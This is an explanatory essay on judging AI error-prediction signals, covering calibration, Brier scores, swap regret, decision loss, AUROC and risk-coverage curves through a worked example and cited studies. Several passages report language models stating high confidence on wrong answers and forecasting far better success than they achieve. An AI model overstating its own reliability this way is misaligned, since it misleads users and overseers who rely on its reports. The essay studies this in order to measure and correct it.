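# Judging AI error-prediction signals by their usefulness to human decision-makers

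## What is an error-prediction signal, and what can a user do with it?

An error-prediction signal is any output that estimates how likely a particular answer from an AI system is to be wrong. It may be a number beside each answer, such as "87% confident", or a warning beside only some answers. Most current research on these signals concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models write wrong answers as fluently as correct ones, so readers can't easily tell them apart by the wording alone.

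An error-prediction signal can be a confidence score, which is a graded number stating the chance that the answer is right. It can also be a warning, which the user sees only when the signal crosses a threshold.

People build these signals mainly to help users know when to trust an answer. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 methods with this stated aim. They found that researchers seldom run studies with people, and argued that the field's standard metrics have little to do with how useful a signal is to the person who sees it. This is a position paper, so the claim about metrics is more an argument than a measurement, but both arithmetic and experiments can test it.

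### Where the signals come from

Most signals come from one of four places: token probabilities, the model's own statement, agreement among repeated answers, or the model's internal activations.

A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each token before picking it. Averaging those probabilities over the whole answer gives a score with almost no extra computation. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, so a single very improbable token pulls the score down. The score measures how expected the wording was, which is not quite the same as whether the content is right. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give the example of "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which have the same meaning but are different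 strings of tokens.

The simplest error-prediction signal is stated confidence, a number that the user, or the software around the model, asks the model to give along with its answer. It is often the only option, because most deployed models do not expose their token probabilities, as Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They also found evidence that the number reflects something inside the model. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, a representation of confidence is already present just after the end of the answer, and the model later uses it to write its rating. When they copied that representation from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell. The representation also accounted for variation in stated confidence that token probabilities could not explain.

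So a model's stated confidence has some basis, but it is often poorly scaled. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per question from three small models. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the scores on wrong answers also clustered near the top of the scale.

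Agreement among repeated samples can also serve as a signal. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The score is the share of answers that match the most common one. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of seven answers out of ten agreeing, for a score of 0.7, and points out that this method takes more computation than answering the question once. It can also miss errors, because a model that makes the same mistake every time will score 1.0.

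The last source is the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way to its output, rather than its text. Researchers record activations for many answers already marked right or wrong, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model that used 30 instead of 7 for the number of days in a week while solving a word problem, then rated its confidence at 5 out of 5. The probe gave the same answer an error score of 0.932 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a single example, chosen as an illustration. Probes trained on mathematics did barely better than guessing on commonsense questions, and even probes trained on commonsense questions were only moderately good at them. Probes also need access to the model's internals, which an ordinary user of a commercial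 chatbot does not have.

### What the score is about

A score of 0.7 can mean either the chance that this particular answer is right or the model's usual success rate on the question. Yang and colleagues separate the two. If a model gets a question right in seven attempts out of ten, 0.7 is exactly correct as a statement about the question. But the answer on the screen is one of those attempts and is either right or wrong, so a perfect score for that answer would be 1 or 0.

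When Yang and colleagues tested a small open model on trivia, it gave some wrong answers to questions it almost never got right, some to questions it almost always got right, and others to questions in between. Some signals can only describe the question. For example, the probes in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) use activations from before the model has written any of its answer, so their scores can't describe a particular answer.

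A forecast of whether a model can solve a problem at all is even further removed from a signal about a single answer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself as having at least a 50% chance of solving, then put a probability on each. The average forecast was 0.617, and the actual success rate was 0.103. Some overshoot is expected because choosing the problems with the highest estimates also selects for overestimates, but this alone is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 percentage points.

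Scores for AI agents are also ambiguous because agents carry out tasks over many steps, and a score may describe one step or the whole task. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that accurate scores for the steps do not determine the score for the task. Suppose a task has two steps that each succeed half the time, so a score of 0.5 is accurate for each. If both steps succeed when the same coin flip lands heads, the whole task succeeds half the time. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task never succeeds.

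A person deciding what to do with an AI's answer cares whether that particular answer is right. Below, "confidence" means the stated chance that the answer is right.

### Accept, check or override

The user can accept the answer, override it with their own judgement, or spend time or effort checking whether it is right.

Setting aside the option of checking, there are four possible outcomes: the AI's answer is right or wrong, and the user follows it or does not. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often each one occurred. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The table shows each outcome as a share of all decisions made by the participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict.

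| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User follows the AI | Correct adherence: 50.8% | Detrimental adherence: 14.1% |
| User overrides the AI | Detrimental override: 24.2% | Corrective override: 10.9% |

These participants made the right decision 61.8% of the time. They would have reached 75% by always following the AI. They overrode it often enough, but more than two thirds of their overrides rejected correct answers. Nobody in this group saw an error-prediction signal. A good one could help users redirect their overrides from the AI's correct answers to its wrong ones. The task was also easier than most because it had only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one automatically produced the right one. A user who rejects a wrong answer to an open question still has to find a better one.

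Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, use the common names for the two bad outcomes, which are over-reliance for accepting wrong advice and under-reliance for rejecting right advice. They also criticize the fourfold scheme for ignoring what the user thought beforehand. Someone who agrees with a correct AI may already have had the right answer, in which case the AI contributed nothing. In 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, participants committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's.

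Checking comes before either row of the table, when the user spends effort to learn which column the answer belongs in. In the interviews and survey responses reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's answers, and about half said they check selectively, depending on the situation. These are self-reports, so participants may overstate how much they check. The selective checkers have the most to gain from a signal, because someone who checks everything isn't deciding whether to check.

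*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) presents an economic model in which readers of research can trust a result, verify it or ignore it. Verifying is worthwhile only when the probability that the result is right falls in a middle range. Readers do better to trust a result that is very likely right and ignore one that is very likely wrong. If verification becomes burdensome enough, this range disappears and no result is worth verifying.

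Users of agents must also decide when to check, because an early mistake can spoil every step after it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their errors. Stopping for confirmation at calculated intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. In an earlier, smaller study, one participant said that doing the task by hand would be better than checking every step.

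Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, use a simple mathematical model in which the user either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task alone. Solving takes effort, mistakes carry a penalty, and the user treats the AI's confidence as the probability that its recommendation is correct. Such a user should accept whenever the confidence reaches a minimum, called the decision threshold. The threshold rises when mistakes carry a larger penalty or the user becomes more skilled, and it falls when solving the task takes more effort.

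### Calibration, discrimination and usefulness

A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% should be correct. Researchers usually summarize the mismatch in one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). Models can be underconfident or overconfident. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that, when naming the author of a text, Claude Fable 5.2 had an average stated confidence of 17.5% and was right 27.0% of the time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% and was right 5% of the time. The most accurate model is not always the best calibrated, as *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found when it compared 15 models on 200 questions.

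Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the scores, so a signal can discriminate well even if every score is far too high. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

A signal can have either calibration or discrimination without the other. Both Wang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues give the example of a signal that assigns every answer the same score, the AI's overall accuracy. This signal is perfectly calibrated but can't separate right answers from wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with a reward for calibrated confidence, its calibration error fell but its discrimination did not improve. The model had mostly shifted its scores among a few values it used often.

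A signal's usefulness is how much it improves its user's decisions, so it depends on the user as well as the signal, including how serious mistakes are for that user and how burdensome checks are. Usefulness has two versions, which can differ greatly. A signal's value of information is how much the best possible use of it would improve on the best decision made without it. The realised gain is how much people's decisions actually improve when they see the signal, and it can be smaller or even negative.

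### Three signals for the same 1,000 answers

We can compare these properties on equal terms using an invented example. An AI gives 1,000 answers, 800 right and 200 wrong. The user can accept or check each answer. A check takes 1 minute of work and always repairs any error. Each error the user fails to catch adds 10 minutes of work.

This is close to Bansal and colleagues' model, but simplified by assuming that the user's own work never contains a mistake. It also leaves out the option of overriding the AI's answer without checking it, because this user has no independent opinion about the answers.

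The same AI could have any of three signals. Signal A gives every answer a score of 0.80. Signal B gives 700 of the answers a score of 0.95 and the other 300 a score of 0.45. Signal C uses the same two groups as B but scores them 0.99 and 0.92.

| Answers | Right | Wrong | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 665 | 35 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 300 | 135 | 165 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.92 |
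| **1,000 in all** | **800** | **200** | | | |

Signal C gives a score of 0.92 to a group where the AI is wrong more often than right. Scores that high are common. In the tests reported in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol scored almost all its answers between 90 and 100 on a 100-point scale, averaging about 98, and was right about 82% of the time. The small differences within such a narrow band may not separate right answers from wrong ones as well as C's scores do, and how well they do so will vary from model to model.

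B is the easy choice for the user if it is available. Choosing between A and C is harder, because A always gives the same accurate number, while C's numbers are far too high but separate the safer answers from the riskier ones.

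## What does calibration tell a user?

A signal is perfectly calibrated if, at every score it gives, the share of right answers equals the score. In symbols, P(right | score = p) = p for every p. Signals A and B are both perfectly calibrated. For instance, B's two groups are right 95% and 45% of the time, which matches their scores. Signal C is miscalibrated at both of its scores, slightly at 0.99 and badly at 0.92, where only 45% of the answers are right.

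A user can take a calibrated signal's numbers at face value, which is useful, but those numbers may carry very little information. Signal A passes only because it gives every answer the same score and that score matches the overall accuracy, so it doesn't help the user find the 200 wrong answers.

### Expected calibration error

To compute ECE, researchers sort the answers into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. For each bin they take the gap between the average score and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

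ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average score in bin|

ECE is 0 for A and B. With each of C's scores in its own bin, ECE for C is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.169, or about 0.17. Ten equal bins would put both scores in the top bin, but the result would be the same because both scores are too high.

Bins can hide errors that run in opposite directions. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains, and at 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. With five equal bins, all the forecasts fall in the bin from 40% to 60%, where the average forecast is 50% and it rains half the time, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. With ten bins, a boundary at 50% separates the two groups of forecasts, and the ECE rises to about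 0.5.

Better bins can't fully solve this. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) explain in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that no method can estimate ECE reliably without some assumption about how accuracy varies with the score. If scores vary continuously, almost every answer has a unique score, and one answer isn't enough to estimate the accuracy at that score. Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the answers by score, subtracts each answer's score from its outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and multiplies the differences for each neighbouring pair. If the signal is calibrated, the products average out to zero. If it is overconfident over some range of scores, the differences there average below zero, which makes the average product positive.

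*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) introduced a measure of the same name that replaces the bins with a moving average. At each point on the scale, it averages the differences between outcome and score, giving the nearest answers the most weight. The method sets the width of this neighbourhood equal to the resulting error, so users don't choose it themselves. Smooth ECE is roughly how far the scores would have to move, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. For the rain forecasts it is below 0.01, since moving every forecast to 50% is enough. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that another measure is also known as smooth ECE, and that the "smooth calibration error" is a third measure.

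These estimation problems are probably less serious for stated confidence than for token probabilities or probes, because language models tend to give round numbers. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that chat models gave rounded scores 91% of the time in one test. Many answers therefore share the same score, which makes their accuracy easy to estimate.

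### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the calculation doesn't require grouping answers into bins. A right answer with a confidence score of 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the total before averaging, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. *Blind Spots* (2026) uses the Brier score to grade language models' forecasts of whether they will complete a task.

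A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its true estimate of the chance that an answer is right. If that chance is 70%, a score of 0.70 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while a score of 0.90 gives 0.25 (lower is better). Measures with this property are called proper scoring rules. ECE lacks it, because a forecaster can get a perfect ECE by giving every answer the overall accuracy as its score, even if it knows that some answers are more likely to be right than others.

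When a signal uses a limited set of scores, its Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between each score and the accuracy of the answers given that score, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy at each score and the overall accuracy. It is high when the signal sorts answers into groups with very different accuracies. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.8 × 0.2, and does not depend on the signal.

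| | Signal A | Signal B | Signal C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.169 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0 | 0.0674 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.0525 | 0.0525 |
| Uncertainty | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| **Brier score** | **0.1600** | **0.1075** | **0.1749** |

B has the best Brier score, but A scores better than C, even though A contains no information about individual answers and C contains as much as B. Anyone with a record of past answers can turn C into B by replacing 0.99 with 0.95 and 0.92 with 0.45, but no relabelling can turn A into B.

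Real signals can resemble C. The forecasts that Khaitan and colleagues collected for open conjectures were far too high, yet they ranked the problems moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.714 (0.5 is chance). In *ConfidenceBench*, several models with reasonable accuracy had worse Brier scores than a calibrated baseline that guesses at random. A poor Brier score can therefore come from a model that is accurate but overconfident, which is visible only when the score is split.

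### Swap regret

The best argument for calibration is that miscalibrated scores can mislead people who believe them. Suppose a user takes signal C's scores at face value. By those scores, accepting an answer with a 92% chance of being right adds an expected 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 minutes of work, which is less than the 1 minute a check takes. At 99%, accepting adds only 0.1 minutes. So the user accepts all 1,000 answers, and the 200 errors add 2,000 minutes of work.

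Swap regret is the most time the user could have saved through a consistent replacement, such as checking every answer they accepted. It is calculated after the user learns which answers were wrong, but checking only the 200 wrong answers doesn't count as a consistent replacement. Checking everything would have taken 1,000 minutes, which is 1,000 fewer than the user lost by accepting everything, so the swap regret is 1,000 minutes, or 1 minute per answer.

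B's user accepts the 700 safer answers and checks the other 300. Checking the 700 as well would take 700 minutes and save only 350 minutes. Accepting the 300 without checking them would save 300 minutes of checking but add 1,650 minutes of errors. Neither change would save time overall, so the swap regret is zero.

People who take calibrated predictions at face value have no swap regret, whatever their costs and options. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) traces this result to Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, who showed it in 1997. The converse also holds. If nobody who takes a set of predictions at face value would have swap regret, whatever their costs and options, then the predictions are calibrated.

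If answers with a score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time, the best action for a 95% chance is also the best action for that group of answers. When this holds at every score, a user who picks the best action for each score can't do better by consistently replacing one action with another. When it fails, such a replacement can help. Suppose that answers with a score of 0.92 are right only 45% of the time, and that the user faces a decision where every score leads to a different action, such as a bet whose best size depends on the exact probability. The bet that suits 92% is too large for this group, so the user gains by replacing it with the bet that suits 45%.

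A single user doesn't need full calibration. As Roth and Shi point out, one user has no swap regret as long as the scores are right on average within each set of cases that leads to the same action. Someone who accepts at scores of 0.90 and above needs the average score to match the accuracy in the cases they accept and in the cases they don't, so small errors at individual scores can cancel out within each group. But a company that shows scores to millions of people doesn't know their thresholds, and calibration protects all of these users whatever thresholds they use.

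### Calibration Decision Loss

ECE measures how far the stated chances are from the actual ones, not how much a user loses by trusting them. The user loses only when the stated chance and the actual chance fall on opposite sides of the threshold at which their decision changes. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of forecasts of 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time, and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. These forecasts have an ECE of 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella at 50% or above loses nothing by trusting them, because corrected forecasts would lead to the same choices.

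Calibration Decision Loss (CDL) measures how much a user can lose by trusting miscalibrated scores. For a decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss is the average amount the user would gain if each score were replaced with the actual frequency of the outcome at that score. CDL is the largest such loss over all these decisions.

With corrected scores, C's user would accept the 700 safer answers and check the other 300, which saves 1,350 minutes. This is more than the swap regret of 1,000 minutes because the user can now treat the two groups differently. The saving is 0.135 per answer if the 10 minutes lost to an uncaught error count as 1. Other users could lose more, and a formula from Hu and Wu puts C's CDL between about 0.14 and 0.28.

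Hu and Wu prove that CDL is at least ECE squared and at most twice ECE. Anyone who trusts a signal with an ECE near zero therefore loses little from its miscalibration, but a moderate ECE may also cause little loss. Suppose 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 levels, and every level is off by 10 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.1. For the umbrella decision, only the levels within 10 points of 50% can lead to a wrong choice, and the average loss is at most about 0.02.

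U-calibration is a weaker standard. It compares a user who trusts the forecasts with someone who takes the same action every time, and the U-calibration error is the user's largest shortfall across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. Hu and Wu describe forecasts of 25% for events that never happen and 75% for events that always do. These forecasts are miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.25, but their U-calibration error is zero because nobody who trusts them does worse than with a constant forecast of 50%. Someone who acts only on forecasts of 90% or above still misses every event, and CDL counts that loss while U-calibration does not.

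U-calibration is a sensible minimum requirement for a user deciding whether to look at a signal. C doesn't meet even this requirement, because a user who trusts it spends 2,000 minutes, while checking everything would have taken 1,000.

### Measures that are both testable and useful

Like ECE, CDL can't be estimated reliably from a sample when the scores vary continuously. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) says a measure should be testable, meaning that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it, and actionable, meaning that a low value guarantees good decisions. ECE is actionable but not testable.

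The smooth calibration error has the opposite problem. Its weights on the errors may change only gradually as the score changes, so opposite errors at nearly equal scores cancel out. If the forecast chance of rain is 50.01% on every dry day and 49.99% on every wet day, the measure is about 0.0001. Yet a person who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% makes the wrong choice every day.

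Hartline and colleagues repair such signals by adding random noise to the scores. If the scores are a small distance ε from perfect calibration, the noise reduces both ECE and CDL to around the square root of ε, and they prove that no method of adjusting each score separately can guarantee a better rate. In the rain example, noise makes the two forecasts almost indistinguishable, so the umbrella user is right about half the time instead of never. The noise makes the forecasts trustworthy but removes most of the information in them. The original forecasts separated wet days from dry ones perfectly, so a user who had learned to read them backwards would have been right every day.

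Rossellini and colleagues propose Cutoff Calibration Error instead. For each range of scores, they sum the differences between outcome and score, then divide by the total number of answers. The error is the largest absolute result across all possible ranges. It is testable, and a low value guarantees that a user can't gain much from reinterpreting the scores in any way that keeps their order. They defend this restriction as common sense, since nobody takes an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%.

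Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that the restriction leaves out some kinds of miscalibration. In their experiments, Cutoff Calibration Error stopped tracking swap regret when the best reinterpretation changed the order of the scores. They also prove that no measure can be fully testable and actionable for a user who acts on the exact score. If every score in a sample is different, a user could reinterpret each one in hindsight to match its outcome, so even a perfectly calibrated signal seems to leave regret, however large the sample.

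Their solution is to have the user round the score to a grid and then act on the rounded number as if it were the true chance. The grid is coarser when the signal is worse calibrated. Their measure, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), limits this user's swap regret for any decision, and its estimation error shrinks with more data almost as fast as is mathematically possible. Rounding is a small change for the user because, as Rossellini and colleagues note, a doctor rarely needs to tell a 73% risk from a 74% one.

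### What the guarantee leaves out

These results protect a user from being misled by the numbers, but they don't make the numbers informative. A's user checks all 1,000 answers, and 800 of those checks find no error. The user still has no swap regret, because no rule that uses only A's score could do better.

The guarantee also assumes that the user has only the score to rely on, but a doctor or a programmer often has some idea of which answers look wrong. The guarantee helps only if the score changes what someone does. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the models themselves, which can have a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if their confidence never affects what they write.

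Calibration also depends on which questions are asked. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, stress that a signal can be calibrated on a whole test but badly miscalibrated on parts of it. For example, if an AI is right on 95% of arithmetic questions and 65% of legal ones, a constant score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated on an even mix of the two. But for a lawyer who asks only legal questions, that score is 15 points higher than the AI's accuracy.

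### How well calibrated are current language models?

Most studies find that models are overconfident, but the degree varies greatly with the model and the questions. In a preregistered test by Michael and colleagues, 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. This pattern arises if confidence is only loosely related to accuracy.

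The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the type of question. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Life tables supply the true chance. For the 1-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for chat models, although the two groups' guesses were almost equally good.

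Newer models still differ this much in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Claude Fable 5 gave 97 of its 123 answers a score of 90 or more. These scores averaged 94.5, and 94.8% of those answers were right. It was overconfident on the 20 answers it scored in the 80s, of which 65% were right. Its ECE over all answers works out to about 0.05, compared with about 0.16 for GPT-5.6-sol on the same kind of question.

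Calibration is far worse on unfamiliar material. *MSQA* (2026) tested models on questions rooted in many languages and cultures. When they stated more than 90% confidence, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time. ECE ranged from 0.34 for GPT-5.2-high to 0.68 for Qwen3-Next. *MSQA* describes the GPT-5.2-high result as reasonable, which seems too favorable because the error is twice that of signal C.

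*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. *ConfidenceBench* found that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four of its question types. Users therefore can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

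### Calibrated but incoherent scores

A deeper objection from Matta and colleagues is that calibration doesn't require the scores to make sense together as probabilities. If an AI answers the same question twice, once with "Paris" and once with "Lyon", signal A gives both answers 0.80, although at most one can be right.

They looked for such contradictions mainly in one open model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. Its stated confidences in rival answers to the same question should have added up to 1, but came to about 6 on average. They also used two-step questions. Giving the model the answer to the first step makes the question easier, so its confidence should not fall, but it fell on 31% of the questions when they measured it by agreement among 16 samples.

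The experiments support the objection less well than the logic does, because neither signal was well calibrated. The root-mean-square calibration error was 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.25 for agreement. The experiments show that poorly calibrated signals can be incoherent, but only the constant-score example covers a perfectly calibrated one. Poor calibration and incoherence are also not entirely separate. Asking a small Llama model to think step by step cut its calibration error by 22% and one type of incoherence by 41%.

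Incoherence alone does not harm a user who trusts the scores and acts on one answer at a time, because the theorem on swap regret requires only calibration. It does matter to a user who combines scores, for example to judge whether all five answers in a chain are right.

Checking whether a model's probabilities are coherent can also help locate errors. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether the probabilities given by seven frontier models satisfy the law of total probability. Under this law, the chance of an event must equal its average chance across the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each one is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models, and a model's judgment was more likely to be wrong on items where it was persistently incoherent.

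## What do discrimination scores and selective-prediction curves measure?

Measures of discrimination depend only on how a signal orders the answers, so signals B and C get identical results on all of them.

### AUROC

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To compute it, researchers pair every right answer with every wrong one and find the fraction of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, so a perfect signal gets 1.

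The example has 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, which makes 160,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Under B, the right answer has the higher score in 109,725 pairs (665 × 165), the wrong answer has the higher score in 4,725 (135 × 35), and the other 45,550 are ties. Counting each tie as half a pair gives 132,500, so B's AUROC is about 0.83. C has the same AUROC. Under A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.50.

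Papers also use AUROC to measure how well a classifier sorts cases by label, which is different from how well it detects its own errors. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) report both in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, for models that read a text and give the probability that it contains a hallucination, meaning false or unsupported content. If a model puts this probability at 2%, the text's score for the label AUROC is 0.02, near the bottom of the ranking. Its score for the error-detection AUROC is 0.98, because the model is 98% confident in its verdict of "no hallucination". The label AUROC shows how well the model finds hallucinations, and the error-detection AUROC shows whether its confidence is lower when its verdict is wrong.

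*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.851 for GPT-5.5 on 200 legal cases. This score measures how well the model ranked the cases by their chance of ending in a finding of a violation. It is easy to mistake for a measure of how well the model's errors can be predicted, but a lawyer can't use it to tell which predictions to doubt.

Like calibration, AUROC depends on the mix of questions. Suppose the AI that is right on 95% of arithmetic questions and 65% of legal ones uses those rates as its scores. On an even mix, its AUROC is 0.73. But a lawyer who asks only legal questions sees a score of 0.65 every time, so the AUROC on those questions is 0.50.

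### FPR95 and the precision-recall area

The false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) describes a single threshold. Researchers lower the threshold until 95% of the right answers pass, then report the share of wrong answers that pass too. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested a standard image classifier with an AUROC of 0.91 and found that 45% of its errors passed this threshold.

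The precision-recall area (AUPR) is the average precision of a signal's flags over all levels of recall. When the flags are meant to catch errors, precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that the signal flags. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on how common errors are. When Zhu and colleagues moved from an easy set of images to a harder one, AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85, but AUPR for errors rose from 0.44 to 0.67. The signal ranked answers less accurately, but the classifier's error rate rose from about 6% to about 28%, so a flagged answer was more likely to be wrong. AUPR for right answers was 0.99 on the easy set, so a reported AUPR means little unless the paper specifies whether it is for errors or right answers.

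### Building a risk-coverage curve

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases.

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every coverage. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual construction, in which an evaluator sorts the predictions by confidence, keeps the top fraction, withholds the rest, and computes the error rate among those kept. The evaluator repeats this for every fraction, from a single prediction to all of them.

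For signal B, the 700 answers with a score of 0.95 come first. They include 35 errors, so selective risk at 70% coverage is 5%. At higher coverage, the system also accepts answers from the riskier group, 55% of which are wrong, and selective risk rises to 20% at full coverage. In the table, ties are broken at random. The table also includes a perfect signal, which ranks every right answer above every wrong one.

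| Coverage | Signal A | Signals B and C | Perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 70% | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 11.3% | 0% |
| 90% | 20% | 16.1% | 11.1% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Real curves are smoother. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives an example of an image classifier with a selective risk of 29% at full coverage and 6% at half coverage.

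The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better. It is 0.20 for A and about 0.075 for B and C. Even a perfect signal has an AURC above zero, because once coverage exceeds the AI's accuracy, only wrong answers are left to accept. If the overall error rate is r, this minimum AURC is approximately r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), or about 0.021 in the example. Geifman and colleagues proposed subtracting this minimum, which gives the excess AURC, to compare signals more fairly across tasks of different difficulty.

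### How AURC weights errors

AURC gives very heavy weight to the most confident errors, as Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. If the most confident answer is wrong, selective risk is 100% when the system keeps only that answer, at least 50% when it keeps two, and at least 10% when it keeps ten. AURC averages all of these values.

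An error ranked k-th out of N adds (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/N) ÷ N to AURC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for very large samples, in which an error's weight grows without limit as the error nears the top of the ranking.

With 1,000 answers, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place. Moving an error from 10th place to first raises AURC about as much as moving one from last place to 60th. The move to first puts the error ahead of at most nine more right answers, while the move to 60th can put it ahead of hundreds.

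As a result, a system can have a better AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a worse ranking. Traub and colleagues found such a case when they compared two methods on a standard set of images. The more accurate method had the worse AURC mainly because of a few very confident errors. Four of its 446 errors fell within the top 27% of its ranking. Many of the images with such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC may partly reflect mistakes in the test set.

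Their alternative uses the generalised risk, which is the share of all answers that the system both accepts and gets wrong. At 70% coverage, B's generalised risk is 35 out of 1,000, or 3.5%, while its selective risk is 35 out of 700, or 5%. The denominator is always all 1,000 answers, so a single error can't dominate the start of the curve. The average generalised risk over all coverages is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). In AUGRC, an error ranked first counts only about twice as much as one ranked 500th.

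AUGRC also has an exact relation to accuracy (acc) and AUROC:

AUGRC = acc × (1 − acc) × (1 − AUROC) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

If two answers are drawn at random, the first term is half the chance that one is right, the other is wrong, and the wrong one has the higher score. The second term is half the chance that both are wrong.

 For B, the formula gives 0.16 × 0.172 + 0.02, or about 0.048. For A it gives 0.16 × 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.10.

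| | Signal A | Signals B and C | Perfect signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| AURC | 0.200 | 0.075 | 0.021 |
| Excess AURC | 0.179 | 0.054 | 0 |
| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.048 | 0.020 |

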